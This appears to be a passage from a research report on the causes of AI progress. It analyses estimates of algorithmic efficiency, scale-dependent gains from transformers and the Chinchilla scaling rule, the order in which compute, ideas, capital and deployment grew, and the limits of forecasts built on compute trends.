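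Comparisons of this kind often use only a few models and can go badly wrong. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 240 million, in a year.

Methods may also matter more for catching up with the frontier than for advancing it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the effect of scale from the effects of methods that all developers share and methods that one company keeps to itself. It finds that both kinds of method matter most for smaller models that match older, larger ones, and less at the frontier. A rate measured on these smaller models should therefore not be applied to the frontier. The existence of private methods also confirms Whitfill's premise that laboratories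 differ in skill within the same year.

Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), finds much slower progress in a setting with better controls. He compares the original GPT-2 with records from a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Contestants all use the same data and publish their methods. He estimates that methods improved 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.2-fold including better data and better use of data. The contest avoids most of the guesswork in the other studies, but it provides little evidence about methods that help only in large models, and some winning methods may work only at that size.

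Some of these studies agree closely, but they are not fully independent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates, including nine months for images, 8.4 months for language, and a 3.2-fold yearly fall in the price of running models that its source attributes to better algorithms. Erdil and Besiroglu worked on both the image and language studies and used much the same formula in each, so a flaw in it would affect both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) relies on a single 2024 study for its figure of two- to sixfold a year, a much narrower range than the later work supports.

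Ho's best guess is now about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. This estimate covers recent progress, including improvements after pretraining, so it doesn't replace the threefold estimate for 2012 to 2023.

### Causes outside the formulas

None of these formulas has a separate term for capital. Higher spending supplied about 60% of the growth in compute for frontier models from 2016 to 2023. Applying that share to the 45% of progress in image classification attributed to compute would attribute about 27% of the total to capital. But the periods and models don't match, and the calculation leaves out the money spent on salaries for the people who found better methods. The formulas have no term for deployment either, so these studies cannot show whether revenue or user feedback helped to produce the next model.

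The language study counts better data as better methods, and Ho and colleagues say they can't separate the two. In his 2026 review, Ho suspects that better data explains most of the recent gains. One of his examples is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself.

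Gundlach is more sceptical. Andrej Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on one benchmark with fewer than 30 billion tokens of filtered text, compared with about 100 billion for the original. Some of that saving came from avoiding repetition, since OpenAI had apparently trained on the same text many times. Gundlach estimates that quality alone accounts for a two- to fourfold gain. Much of Ho's evidence, such as the billions of dollars companies now spend on training data, dates from after 2022 and is of little use for judging the earlier period.

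The language study also leaves out improvements made after pretraining, such as the human feedback that produced InstructGPT. According to Ho's review, Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that individual techniques of this kind usually improved performance by as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Epoch AI later found that, on some benchmarks, reasoning models improved results as much as the transformer had. Nobody has a reliable yearly rate for such gains, because developers seldom publish how much compute they use after pretraining.

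## Whether compute and algorithms can be separated

Most estimates of how much each driver explains assume that compute and algorithms are separable, meaning that a new method multiplies the value of compute by the same factor at every scale. If $L_{\text{old}}(C)$ is the loss that the old method reaches with training compute $C$, separability requires

$$L_{\text{new}}(C) = L_{\text{old}}(kC) \quad \text{for every } C,$$

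with the same $k$ throughout. If $k$ is 3, the new method makes a run of $10^{18}$ FLOP as good as an old one of $3 \times 10^{18}$, and a run of $10^{24}$ as good as an old one of $3 \times 10^{24}$. On a graph of loss against the logarithm of compute, the two methods give the same curve, with one copy shifted sideways.

The number $k$ is the compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, replaces it with a function $f(C)$, defined so that the new method with compute $C/f(C)$ matches the old method with compute $C$. Separability is the special case in which $f$ is constant. If $f$ rises with compute, a laboratory can increase the gain from a method it already has by buying more chips.

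Gundlach and colleagues reason that if compute and algorithms were separable, researchers could measure the gain from each innovation in a small model, combine the gains and get roughly the historical total, which Ho and colleagues put at 22,000-fold. They find that the gains in small models come to far less. They also find two innovations whose value grows with compute. Because compute did grow, those two could account for most of the difference.

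### Removing one innovation at a time

Gundlach and colleagues measured individual gains by replacing one component of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer at a time and comparing the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That was the lowest loss all the versions could reach. A language model with that loss is very poor, and its next-token predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 200 equally likely options.

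| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---:|
| Normalising signals before each block of layers instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW optimizer instead of plain stochastic gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of each token's position | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU units | 1.17-fold |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation, instead of layer normalisation | 1.09-fold |
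| Best instead of worst learning-rate schedule | Under 1.05-fold |

The changes improve efficiency less in combination than their separate estimates predict. Multiplying those estimates, including the one for the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Four changes made to transformers since 2017 were predicted to give a 3.55-fold improvement and gave 1.33-fold. The 7.9-fold and 1.33-fold figures come from fitted curves. Comparing individual training runs gives 5.9-fold and 2.7-fold instead, so the size of the shortfall for the four transformer changes is uncertain.

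Gundlach and colleagues suggest that removing one component from a modern network may hurt performance more than that component's invention improved it. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it.

They then include estimates from other papers for three things they didn't test: twofold for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token; threefold for better data; and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This raises the total to about 76-fold, still 290 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

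### The transformer's growing lead

The second set of experiments compared whole families of models, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters for transformers and 1.6 to 20.5 million for LSTMs, all trained on the same web text. Gundlach and colleagues fitted

$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

to the best results at each level of compute, where 1.9 is their estimate of the loss no model can remove. The exponent $\alpha$ came out at 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows how much more compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with compute $C$:

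$$\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C} \propto C^{\,0.093/0.067 \,-\, 1} \approx C^{0.39}$$

Every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its lead by about 2.4. If the exponents were equal, the lead would stay constant, as separability requires. On the fitted curves, the lead is 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. Extrapolating the curves to 2017 training budgets gives a lead of about 77-fold.

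Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, use published translation results to compare the original transformers with the best earlier systems of similar quality. They estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain, somewhat below the 2017 figure. They had already proposed that the transformer's advantage depends on compute, but their own experiments with small GPT-style models provide weaker support for this. The changes they expected to depend on compute made the smallest models worse, and matched the older methods only as the models grew.

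Separability seems to be a good approximation for most other changes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a transformer's shape hardly matters if its size stays the same. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. In the MIT experiments, the choice of optimizer barely affected the exponent, and a transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the 0.093 of a modern one. Even that small difference would nearly double the value of the modern components if it persisted from $10^{16}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP.

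### Model size against data

The other innovation whose value grew with compute corrected an earlier rule for scaling models. A developer with a fixed compute budget must choose between a larger model and more training text, because $C \approx 6ND$. Kaplan and colleagues, working mainly at OpenAI, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and concluded that the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$ and the best amount of data as $C^{0.27}$. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. Many developers therefore built larger models without adding much data. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

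Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise at DeepMind with more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. They started from the scaling law with separate terms for model size, $A/N^{\alpha}$, and data, $B/D^{\beta}$, and looked for the lowest loss at a fixed budget. A developer gains by moving compute from size to data, or the reverse, until $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$. It follows that

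$$N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains why this leads to a rule of thumb. The fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal, so both powers are close to one half and the best number of tokens per parameter stays at about 20 as the budget changes. Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the powers in two ways that don't use this formula, and all three methods put the power for model size between 0.46 and 0.50.

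They tested the rule by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, including by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that other groups also found it best to increase parameters and tokens at roughly the same rate, but that high-quality text lowers the ideal number of tokens per parameter. The best way to use compute therefore depends partly on the data.

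Part of Kaplan and colleagues' error came from the learning-rate schedule. A model does best when the schedule ends at about the time the training data runs out. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that the OpenAI team used one schedule length for all its models, so losses measured partway through a run were higher than a shorter run with a matching schedule would have reached. Many of the OpenAI models were also very small, and later researchers add that the team didn't count the parameters that store the vocabulary, which make up a large share of a small model.

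A wrong rule of this kind does little harm near the sizes on which researchers fitted it, but more as compute budgets grow. According to a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, switching to the corrected rule gains almost nothing at $10^{19}$ FLOP, 1.2-fold at $10^{20}$ and 3.7-fold at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$.

The formula assumes that developers followed the old rule exactly, which many probably didn't. For Gopher's compute budget, the rule gives about 800 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, and a model trained that way would have used about 14 times the compute needed to reach its loss. By the same loss formula, the Gopher that DeepMind actually built used only about four times the compute needed.

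Developers have since deliberately trained models on more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they overtrain a small model so that it will be cheap to run. A study that counts only training compute would record the extra training compute as a loss of efficiency.

### A steady rise from one idea

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated all these gains to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, which they take as the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. Replacing the LSTM with a transformer scaled by Kaplan and colleagues' rule gives 352-fold, correcting the rule gives 3.7-fold, and everything else, including mixture-of-experts designs, gives 2.6-fold. The product, before rounding, is 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale the first two changes account for

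$$\frac{\ln(352 \times 3.7)}{\ln 3360} \approx 88\%$$

of the gain, with the transformer alone supplying 72%. The remaining gap to the 22,000-fold estimate is 6.5-fold, which better data, tokenizers or many small innovations might fill.

If this is right, measured efficiency can rise steadily without a steady supply of new ideas. Suppose nobody had improved on the transformer after 2017. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, the transformer's lead over the LSTM would still have grown by about 63% a year. A study that compared each year's models with an LSTM would have counted that growth as algorithmic progress, even though it came entirely from using more compute with an idea from 2017.

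Measured efficiency growth therefore depends heavily on the choice of reference model. Gundlach and colleagues take a sequence of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with increasing compute. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows 63% a year. They are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so by that comparison the growth rate is zero. The first comparison measures how much more compute it would take to match today's models with the methods of 2012. The second measures whether methods are still improving on those already in use, which is usually what people who forecast AI progress want to know.

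The transformer first appeared in 2017, but most of its extrapolated effect arrived over the following six years, in step with the growth in compute. Ho and colleagues' data show no clear speed-up, which is consistent with this gradual effect but also with a steady stream of small ideas. Newer models tend to use more compute, so a formula that measures methods only by date can't distinguish the two explanations.

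Algorithmic progress looks much slower with compute held fixed. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues put the whole decade's algorithmic gain at about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would deliver through cheaper hardware. Using an earlier version of their figures, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025 as compute actually grew, but about every 13 months at a constant $10^{18}$ FLOP. Nearly all of the gain at constant compute comes from the switch to transformers, so the 13-month average is misleading.

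### How much the small experiments can support

The LSTM curve is extrapolated far beyond its data. By the $6ND$ rule, the largest LSTM in the experiments took about $10^{17}$ FLOP to train, and the fit uses only results from $10^{16}$ FLOP upwards, so the data span about a factor of ten in compute. Even the 29-fold lead relies on extrapolation, because the curve reaches a loss of 4.4 only at nearly $10^{18}$ FLOP. For 2023, an LSTM that matched a transformer trained with $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP would need about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, close to the training compute of GPT-4.

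Extrapolating this far makes the total gain sensitive to the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the curve fixed at $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still supplied most of the gain on a log scale in every test. The error in Kaplan and colleagues' rule is another reason for caution, because they also extrapolated from small models, and their largest had about 50 times as many parameters as any in the MIT study.

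The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline. It had only one layer, but Gundlach and colleagues found that two layers did worse and improved more slowly with compute. Poor tuning is harder to rule out, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time learning to scale LSTMs. During training, the LSTM's gradients also went back through only 32 tokens, while the transformer could use 128, which may have widened the gap.

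Published models suggest a much smaller effect. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer was equivalent to 6.6 times as much compute at $10^{22}$ FLOP, about a fiftieth of the 352-fold gain in the extrapolation. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, partly because their formula doesn't let an architecture change the exponents. Still, with a disagreement this large, there is much better evidence that the transformer's lead grows with compute than there is for how large it became.

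The experiments also leave out data, which may be the largest omission. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of public model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, better data improved efficiency 12-fold, and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Their comparison starts with GPT-2, so it excludes the switch to transformers. Well-chosen text may also improve scores on these benchmarks more than it improves next-token prediction.

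Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a separate effect for each explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. If the gains were independent, the 12-fold and 3.7-fold efficiency improvements should multiply to 44-fold, but the combined improvement they measured, 1.57-fold a year, compounds to only about 15-fold over the six years. The MIT experiments found a similar shortfall. Patel and Han also think careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. Better data could then become less valuable as compute increases, while the transformer becomes more valuable, and neither gain would be separable from compute.

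Scale-dependence could also be stronger than Gundlach and colleagues suppose. They treat the benefit of mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold, but Forethought cites two studies in which it grows with compute. One puts it at 7-fold for $10^{22}$ FLOP and the other at 20-fold for $10^{20}$. These estimates are inconsistent with each other, so they are better evidence that the benefit grows with compute than of how large it is. However, Epoch AI observes that models improved over the year before its 2026 review without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that improvement more easily than old ideas working better at scale.

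### Experiments and hardware

Compute also influences which ideas researchers find, because they test ideas by training networks. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, treat research as a kind of production:

$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $Y$ is research output, $K$ the stock of computing power, $L$ the number of people in relevant jobs and $A$ their productivity. They set $\alpha$ at 0.20, the share of output that American research organisations don't spend on pay. Computing power doubled about every two years, or 32-fold in a decade. Since $32^{0.2} = 2$, this growth alone would double research output in ten years, which is also the pace they find for papers and patents.

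The close match is weak evidence about experiments, because $\alpha$ comes from payrolls across research organisations in general, and the series for $K$ covers all American computing, with AI assumed to receive a constant share. Douglas and Verstyuk concede that AI's share probably rose in recent years. Their index of machine-learning benchmarks also doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than the number of papers did.

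Finding better algorithms may require large experiments as well as many of them. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Forethought argues that other ideas have an advantage that grows with compute, so even a clumsy version will eventually beat a well-tuned older method, and larger budgets make such ideas easier to notice.

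The transformer is only a partial example. In the MIT experiments, it already had an almost eightfold advantage over the LSTM at around $10^{15}$ FLOP, which a 2010 gaming card could have performed in about half an hour. Someone who had the design could therefore have seen the advantage with little compute. But finding and tuning the design took many more runs, and showing that its lead would grow took larger ones.

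Hardware also affects which ideas succeed. In a 2020 essay, the researcher Sara Hooker argued that an idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if it isn't better than its rivals. She called this the hardware lottery. The transformer suited GPUs better than recurrent networks did, because it lets a GPU work on all the tokens of a text at once.

Measuring efficiency in FLOP leaves out this advantage, because an operation counts the same whether it must wait for the previous one or can run alongside it. An architecture therefore partly determines how much compute a laboratory can put into one training run in a reasonable time. Patel and Han similarly think the main contribution of later model research was to make larger amounts of compute usable. The extrapolated LSTM, which would need $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, may have been impossible to train in practice, even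 for a company that could afford the chips.

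## Which driver led and which followed

The order of the four drivers depends on whether one compares their first appearances or their trend breaks. Banks were using neural networks to read cheques in the 1990s, well before training compute began its rapid growth, but the trend break in deployment came about 12 years after the one in compute. In the table, new evidence is unlikely to change a firm date, while a judged date depends on the analyst's choice of threshold or sample. Capital has two rows because training capital and broad investment moved at different times.

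| Driver | First appearance | Trend break | Large scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2006, convolutional networks on a graphics chip (firm) | About 2010 (judged) | Late 2015, AlphaGo (judged) |
| Algorithmic ideas | 1970, backpropagation; 2017, transformer (firm) | None established | 2012, AlexNet; 2020, GPT-3 (judged) |
| Training capital | Unknown; cost estimates start in late 2015 | None clear before 2022 | 2022, first run above \$10 million (judged) |
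| Broad AI investment | Before 2013, when the series starts | 2022, first fall (firm) | 2020 or 2021, total above \$200 billion (judged) |
| Deployment | 1990s, cheque readers (firm) | December 2022, ChatGPT (firm) | 2016, Google Translate; early 2023, chatbots (judged) |

The AI Index's series for total investment starts in 2013, so it can't show whether the total was already rising before AlexNet. Some older editions give earlier figures, but only for start-ups, which are part of the total. Algorithmic ideas have no established trend break, so writers usually date them by famous papers. This biases any comparison towards showing that ideas came first, because the first paper on a method nearly always appears before any measurable growth.

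### Cheap chips and old ideas

One explanation is that hardware led, because cheap graphics chips made old ideas work. If that is right, the ideas must have failed earlier for lack of computing power and started working soon after the chips went on sale.

Ciresan's 2010 result on handwritten digits is good evidence that computing power had been the obstacle, since his team set a record by running an older kind of network on a GPU. For photographs, computing power was only part of the obstacle, because researchers also lacked enough labelled examples until 2009. A shortage of chips doesn't explain the timing well, because programmable graphics chips were available in 2007, five years before AlexNet, and researchers still left most of the available computing power unused in 2010 and 2011.

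Training compute began to grow faster around 2010, three years before the investment series starts. This suggests that the first cause was hardware rather than money. The missing investment figures matter little here because the acceleration needed hardly any capital. A card that cost about \$500 could train most notable networks of the time in less than a day.

Better methods could also explain it, since improved starting weights and rectified linear units appeared at about the same time. The date of the acceleration is also uncertain, because only seven systems in Sevilla and colleagues' data come from 2010 and 2011, and they fit either era. Adding them to the slow period raises $R^2$, the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, from 0.77 to 0.83, and adding them to the fast period raises it from 0.58 to 0.70. If growth sped up only after 2012, AlexNet may have helped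 to cause it, and the same data would support ideas as the first cause.

### Demonstrations and money

In the ideas-first story, researchers produced a striking result and companies then paid to build on it. The clearest case is Google's purchase of DNNresearch, a company founded by AlexNet's creators, within six months of AlexNet's ImageNet win. According to *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), large technology firms had bought dozens of start-ups over the previous eight years, mainly to acquire AI talent.

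But companies were interested in AI well before 2012. A 2023 study by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, cited in Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI research?*, found that 21% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2004 and nearly 70% in 2020. The AI Index (2021), using the same annual survey of North American universities, gives 44.4% for 2010, so nearly half of the increase came before AlexNet. Google had also put a neural network into Android's voice search a few months before the contest. AlexNet probably had less effect on whether companies wanted AI researchers than on which kind of research they wanted and how much they would pay for it.

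Researchers also shifted toward deep learning. In *Deep learning, deep change?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018) used the words in abstracts to identify deep-learning papers among about 134,000 preprints in computer science and machine learning. These papers made up 3% of the total before 2012 and 15% afterwards. The increase is consistent with a response to AlexNet, but the two averages could also result from a steady rise that began before 2012.

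Klinger and colleagues also studied why some regions specialised in deep learning after 2012. They measured specialisation by dividing deep learning's share of a region's papers by its share of papers worldwide. Across 451 regions, later specialisation was higher where related research and related technology companies had both been strong before 2012. Related research had a clear link with later specialisation at first, but its coefficient fell from 0.16 to almost zero once the model accounted for the combination of the two.

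This suggests that nearby companies helped research to develop, rather than only responding to ideas that came first. The evidence is weak, though. The model explains only about 17% of the variation between regions, and its largest coefficient is for being in China. Klinger and colleagues say they can't rule out other local causes, such as skilled workers, finance or supportive policy.

The leading countries' and regions' share of highly cited deep-learning papers dropped suddenly around 2012 and then rose again. A new idea that outsiders could adopt with few resources would produce this pattern. But the same pattern appeared in computer science as a whole, so it may only reflect more people posting their papers online.

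### From universities to companies

Academic groups still produced most state-of-the-art models around 2012, according to *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024), which examined 173 notable language and vision systems. Companies then quickly became the main producers.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---:|---:|
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
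| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Leading results on 20 benchmarks, by companies alone or with universities | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

These figures, all from Brookings, show that companies came to dominate the largest models far more than they dominated research papers. Universities led on results before companies did, which supports the view that ideas came first in the early 2010s. A shortage of compute may explain why their lead didn't last. In 2021, industry's image-recognition models had on average 29 times as many parameters as academic ones. In Canada, academic demand for GPUs on the national computing platform had risen 25-fold since 2013, and the platform could meet only about a fifth of it.

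Public budgets were small by comparison. American federal agencies spent or planned to spend \$1.5 billion on AI in 2021, about as much as Google had spent on DeepMind alone in 2019.

More recent figures help separate the effect of researchers from that of computing power. Stanford HAI reports that the share of new AI PhDs going into industry peaked at 77% in 2022 and fell to 65% in 2024. The number going into industry rose slightly over those two years, from 280 to 288, but the number taking academic jobs rose much more, from 79 to 145. Yet Stanford HAI's hand-picked list of notable models for 2025 has 87 from industry and one from academia. Universities have regained some people but still produce few notable models, so a lack of compute and money is probably a greater obstacle than a lack of researchers, though new PhDs may also need more than a year or two to produce notable work.

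### Large budgets and large models

The money-first story says that large firms' budgets produced the step up in scale in late 2015. It has three premises:

1. The large models came from companies with large budgets.
2. Lack of money had previously stopped anyone from training them.
3. Nothing else that changed at the time could explain the step.

Sevilla and colleagues write that large corporations trained the models, and that bigger training budgets "presumably" let these companies break the earlier trend. The budget explanation is an inference, since they didn't measure budgets.

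It is much harder to believe that money had been the obstacle. Google's translation system GNMT cost about \$200,000 to train in 2016. If a dollar bought 1.38 times as much computing each year, the same number of operations in 2010 would have cost

$$\$200{,}000 \times 1.38^6 \approx \$1.4 \text{ million}.$$

Google spent \$3.8 billion on research and development in 2010, and such a run would have cost less than a two-thousandth of that. The estimate covers only the final run, not experiments or staff, but even several times the cost would have been trivial for Google. Google lacked a way to spread one training run over enough chips, and it had little reason to think the result would be worth having.

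By 2016, researchers had learned to train networks on many chips at once, links between chips had become faster, and Google had seen what AlexNet and its successors could do. Some of the models of late 2015 required a rich company, but Google had been rich for years, so those models support only in a limited sense the view that capital came first.

The size of the step is also unclear. In their summary, Sevilla and colleagues say the large models used 10 to 100 times more compute, but in their conclusion they put them 100 to 1,000 times above the previous trend. They add that they aren't confident in the distinction between large and regular models. If the step was tenfold, a company could have taken it without a special budget.

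Money became a more serious constraint later. The hardware that trained GPT-4 cost an estimated \$800 million to buy, about six times what OpenAI had ever received in donations. Without Microsoft or a similar backer, OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4 when it did. Even then, the funding may have followed a demonstration. OpenAI's Dota 2 program beat the reigning world champions in April 2019, three months before Microsoft announced its first investment, of \$1 billion.

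### Games and advertising

Video-game players had already paid for most of the engineering in the two gaming cards Krizhevsky used to train AlexNet. Klinger and colleagues point out that cheap microchips made the video-game industry possible, and that the industry then spurred the development of GPUs. Nvidia spent about \$850 million on research and development in the year to January 2011. No university laboratory could have financed spending on that scale, and the market for AI chips was far too small to repay it.

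In the year to January 2016, gaming brought Nvidia \$2.8 billion of its \$5.0 billion revenue, and data centres \$0.3 billion. Data-centre sales did not overtake gaming until the year to January 2023, when they reached \$15.0 billion.

This history strengthens the case that hardware led in the early years. Demand from AI researchers can't have made graphics chips cheap in 2010, because there was hardly any. Google's TPU is different, because Google built it partly for the deployment it expected.

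Advertising paid for much of the corporate research. In 2015 it supplied \$67.4 billion of Alphabet's \$75.0 billion in revenue. Alphabet owned both DeepMind and Google, which had its own AI laboratory. Google used machine learning to predict which advertisements people would click, so relatively simple models in an existing product helped pay for research on larger ones. Deployment therefore contributed to later research, but the size of the effect is unknown because the company hasn't published how much revenue those predictions added.

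Neither game sales nor Google's internal spending fits neatly into the four drivers. Game sales aren't deployment, because they don't put a trained model into a product, and the broad investment totals don't include Google's spending. Comparing only the four series would therefore miss two of the main causes of growth in training compute.

### The fall in investment in 2022

Total AI investment fell by about a third in 2022, the year OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and launched ChatGPT. This is evidence against the idea that total investment set the pace of frontier research from year to year. Large firms' own budgets could still have driven that research, because the total excludes them.

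Conditions outside AI can explain the two largest national falls in private AI investment in 2022. Investment fell by 35.5% in the United States and 41.3% in China, according to Stanford HAI. American interest rates rose from near zero to more than 4% that year, which made risky start-ups less attractive, and strict pandemic lockdowns disrupted business in China. American employers' demand for AI skills kept growing, with AI's average share of job advertisements across industries rising from 1.7% to 1.9%.

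The 2022 total is also no use for testing whether ChatGPT drew in money, because investors had only one month of that year to react. 2023 is a better test. The 2024 edition of the AI Index reported that private investment in generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) rose almost eightfold that year to \$25.2 billion. Private investment in AI as a whole fell again. ChatGPT seems to have changed where investors put their money before it increased the total, which gives some support to the ideas-first story.

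The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, that Microsoft and OpenAI were already in advanced talks about Microsoft's next investment. ChatGPT therefore can't have started the negotiations, though it may have raised the amount or hurried the deal along. The order of events is misleading because Microsoft announced the investment in January 2023, less than eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, which makes it look like a reaction to the chatbot's success.

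### Why lead and lag prove little here

A tempting way to settle the question is to line up the yearly figures for investment and compute and see which moves first. This fails when both series grow steadily. Write their logarithms as

$$x_t = a + gt, \qquad y_t = b + ht,$$

where $g$ and $h$ are the two growth rates. For any lag of $k$ years, it follows that

$$y_t = b + hk + \frac{h}{g}\,(x_{t-k} - a).$$

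Last year's $x$ therefore predicts this year's $y$ perfectly, as does the $x$ from five years ago or, with a negative $k$, from next year. Since the fit is perfect for every $k$, it can't be used to tell which series leads.

The AI Index investment totals grew at a nearly steady rate from 2013 to 2022, and the logarithm of the total has a correlation of 0.98 with the calendar year. Anything else that grew at a steady rate over the decade would match investment about as well, even if it had no connection with AI.

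Economists usually deal with this by comparing yearly growth rates. A standard method, the Granger test, checks whether past growth in one series helps predict growth in another, after accounting for the second series' own past. Ten yearly totals give nine growth rates. Using the previous year's growth as a predictor leaves eight usable years for estimating three numbers, and using the previous two years' growth leaves seven years for estimating five.

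With only eight pairs of figures, a correlation must reach about 0.7 to pass the usual 5% test of significance, so the test would miss many real but moderate effects. Trying several lags raises the risk of finding an effect that isn't there. An analyst who tried five would have a 23% chance of at least one such false positive if the tests were independent. The investment series declines only in 2022, so the result could depend largely on whatever else happened that year.

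The dates aren't accurate enough either. Revisions to the AI Index moved the year of fastest growth from 2021 to 2020, and one year is about the length of lag an analyst would look for. Compute data have a similar problem because they use a model's publication date, which for GPT-4 was seven months after training ended.

Longer and better data series would still not be enough to show which driver caused which, because people act in anticipation of later events. Shops sell Christmas cards before Christmas, but the cards don't cause it. Similarly, a laboratory may raise money because it already plans a large training run. The money then appears in the data before the compute, although the plan caused both.

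Better evidence would come from outside events that change one driver without directly changing the others. Klinger and colleagues suggest using changes in regulation or industrial policy. A chip shortage could also work, because it limits compute without making researchers less inventive. If laboratories short of chips were then slower to develop better methods, that would be good evidence that compute drives ideas.

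## Forecasts built on one driver, checked against what happened

Between 2018 and 2022, several researchers extrapolated the growth in training compute and concluded that developers would soon be unable to pay for it. But developers have raised the training compute of frontier language models about fivefold a year since 2020. Many errors in these forecasts came from drivers that the forecasters held fixed or barely studied.

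Pessimism about compute began soon after OpenAI published its estimate of the trend. According to *On AI and Compute*, Ben Garfinkel argued that if huge increases in compute drove recent progress, people should expect less from adding more compute.

### The price of a lower error rate

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, gathered 1,058 papers and compared the systems' error rates with the compute behind them. For ImageNet they fitted

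$$\text{compute} \propto \left(\frac{1}{\text{error}}\right)^{k}.$$

When they estimated compute from the training hardware, $k$ came out at about 14, so halving the error would take $2^{14}$, or about 16,000, times as much compute. In theory, $k$ could be as low as 4, in which case halving the error would take only 16 times as much. Halving the error takes at least four times as many examples, and they reasoned that the number of parameters must grow in step with the examples. Compute depends on the product of the two, so it would grow by a factor of four times four.

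The best network of the time got 11.5% of its first guesses wrong and cost roughly \$1 million to train. Thompson and colleagues estimated that cutting the error to 5% would take 100,000 times as much compute and cost about \$100 billion. An exponential curve fitted the same data about equally well and gave a cost of $10^{19}$ dollars. They didn't expect anyone to pay such sums. The figures showed how much more efficient chips and methods would have to become, and Thompson and colleagues concluded that a lack of compute would soon hold deep learning back.

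These costs assume the chips and methods of 2020. But Thompson and colleagues estimated that three years of better methods helped about as much as a tenfold increase in compute. At that pace, methods alone would supply the missing factor of 100,000 in 15 years. If a dollar also bought 38% more computing each year, as Cottier and colleagues estimated, the cost would fall back to \$1 million in under 11 years. These timelines are this report's calculations, and they may be too optimistic. Thompson and colleagues warn that better methods may help less at the frontier, and that finding them may itself take more compute.

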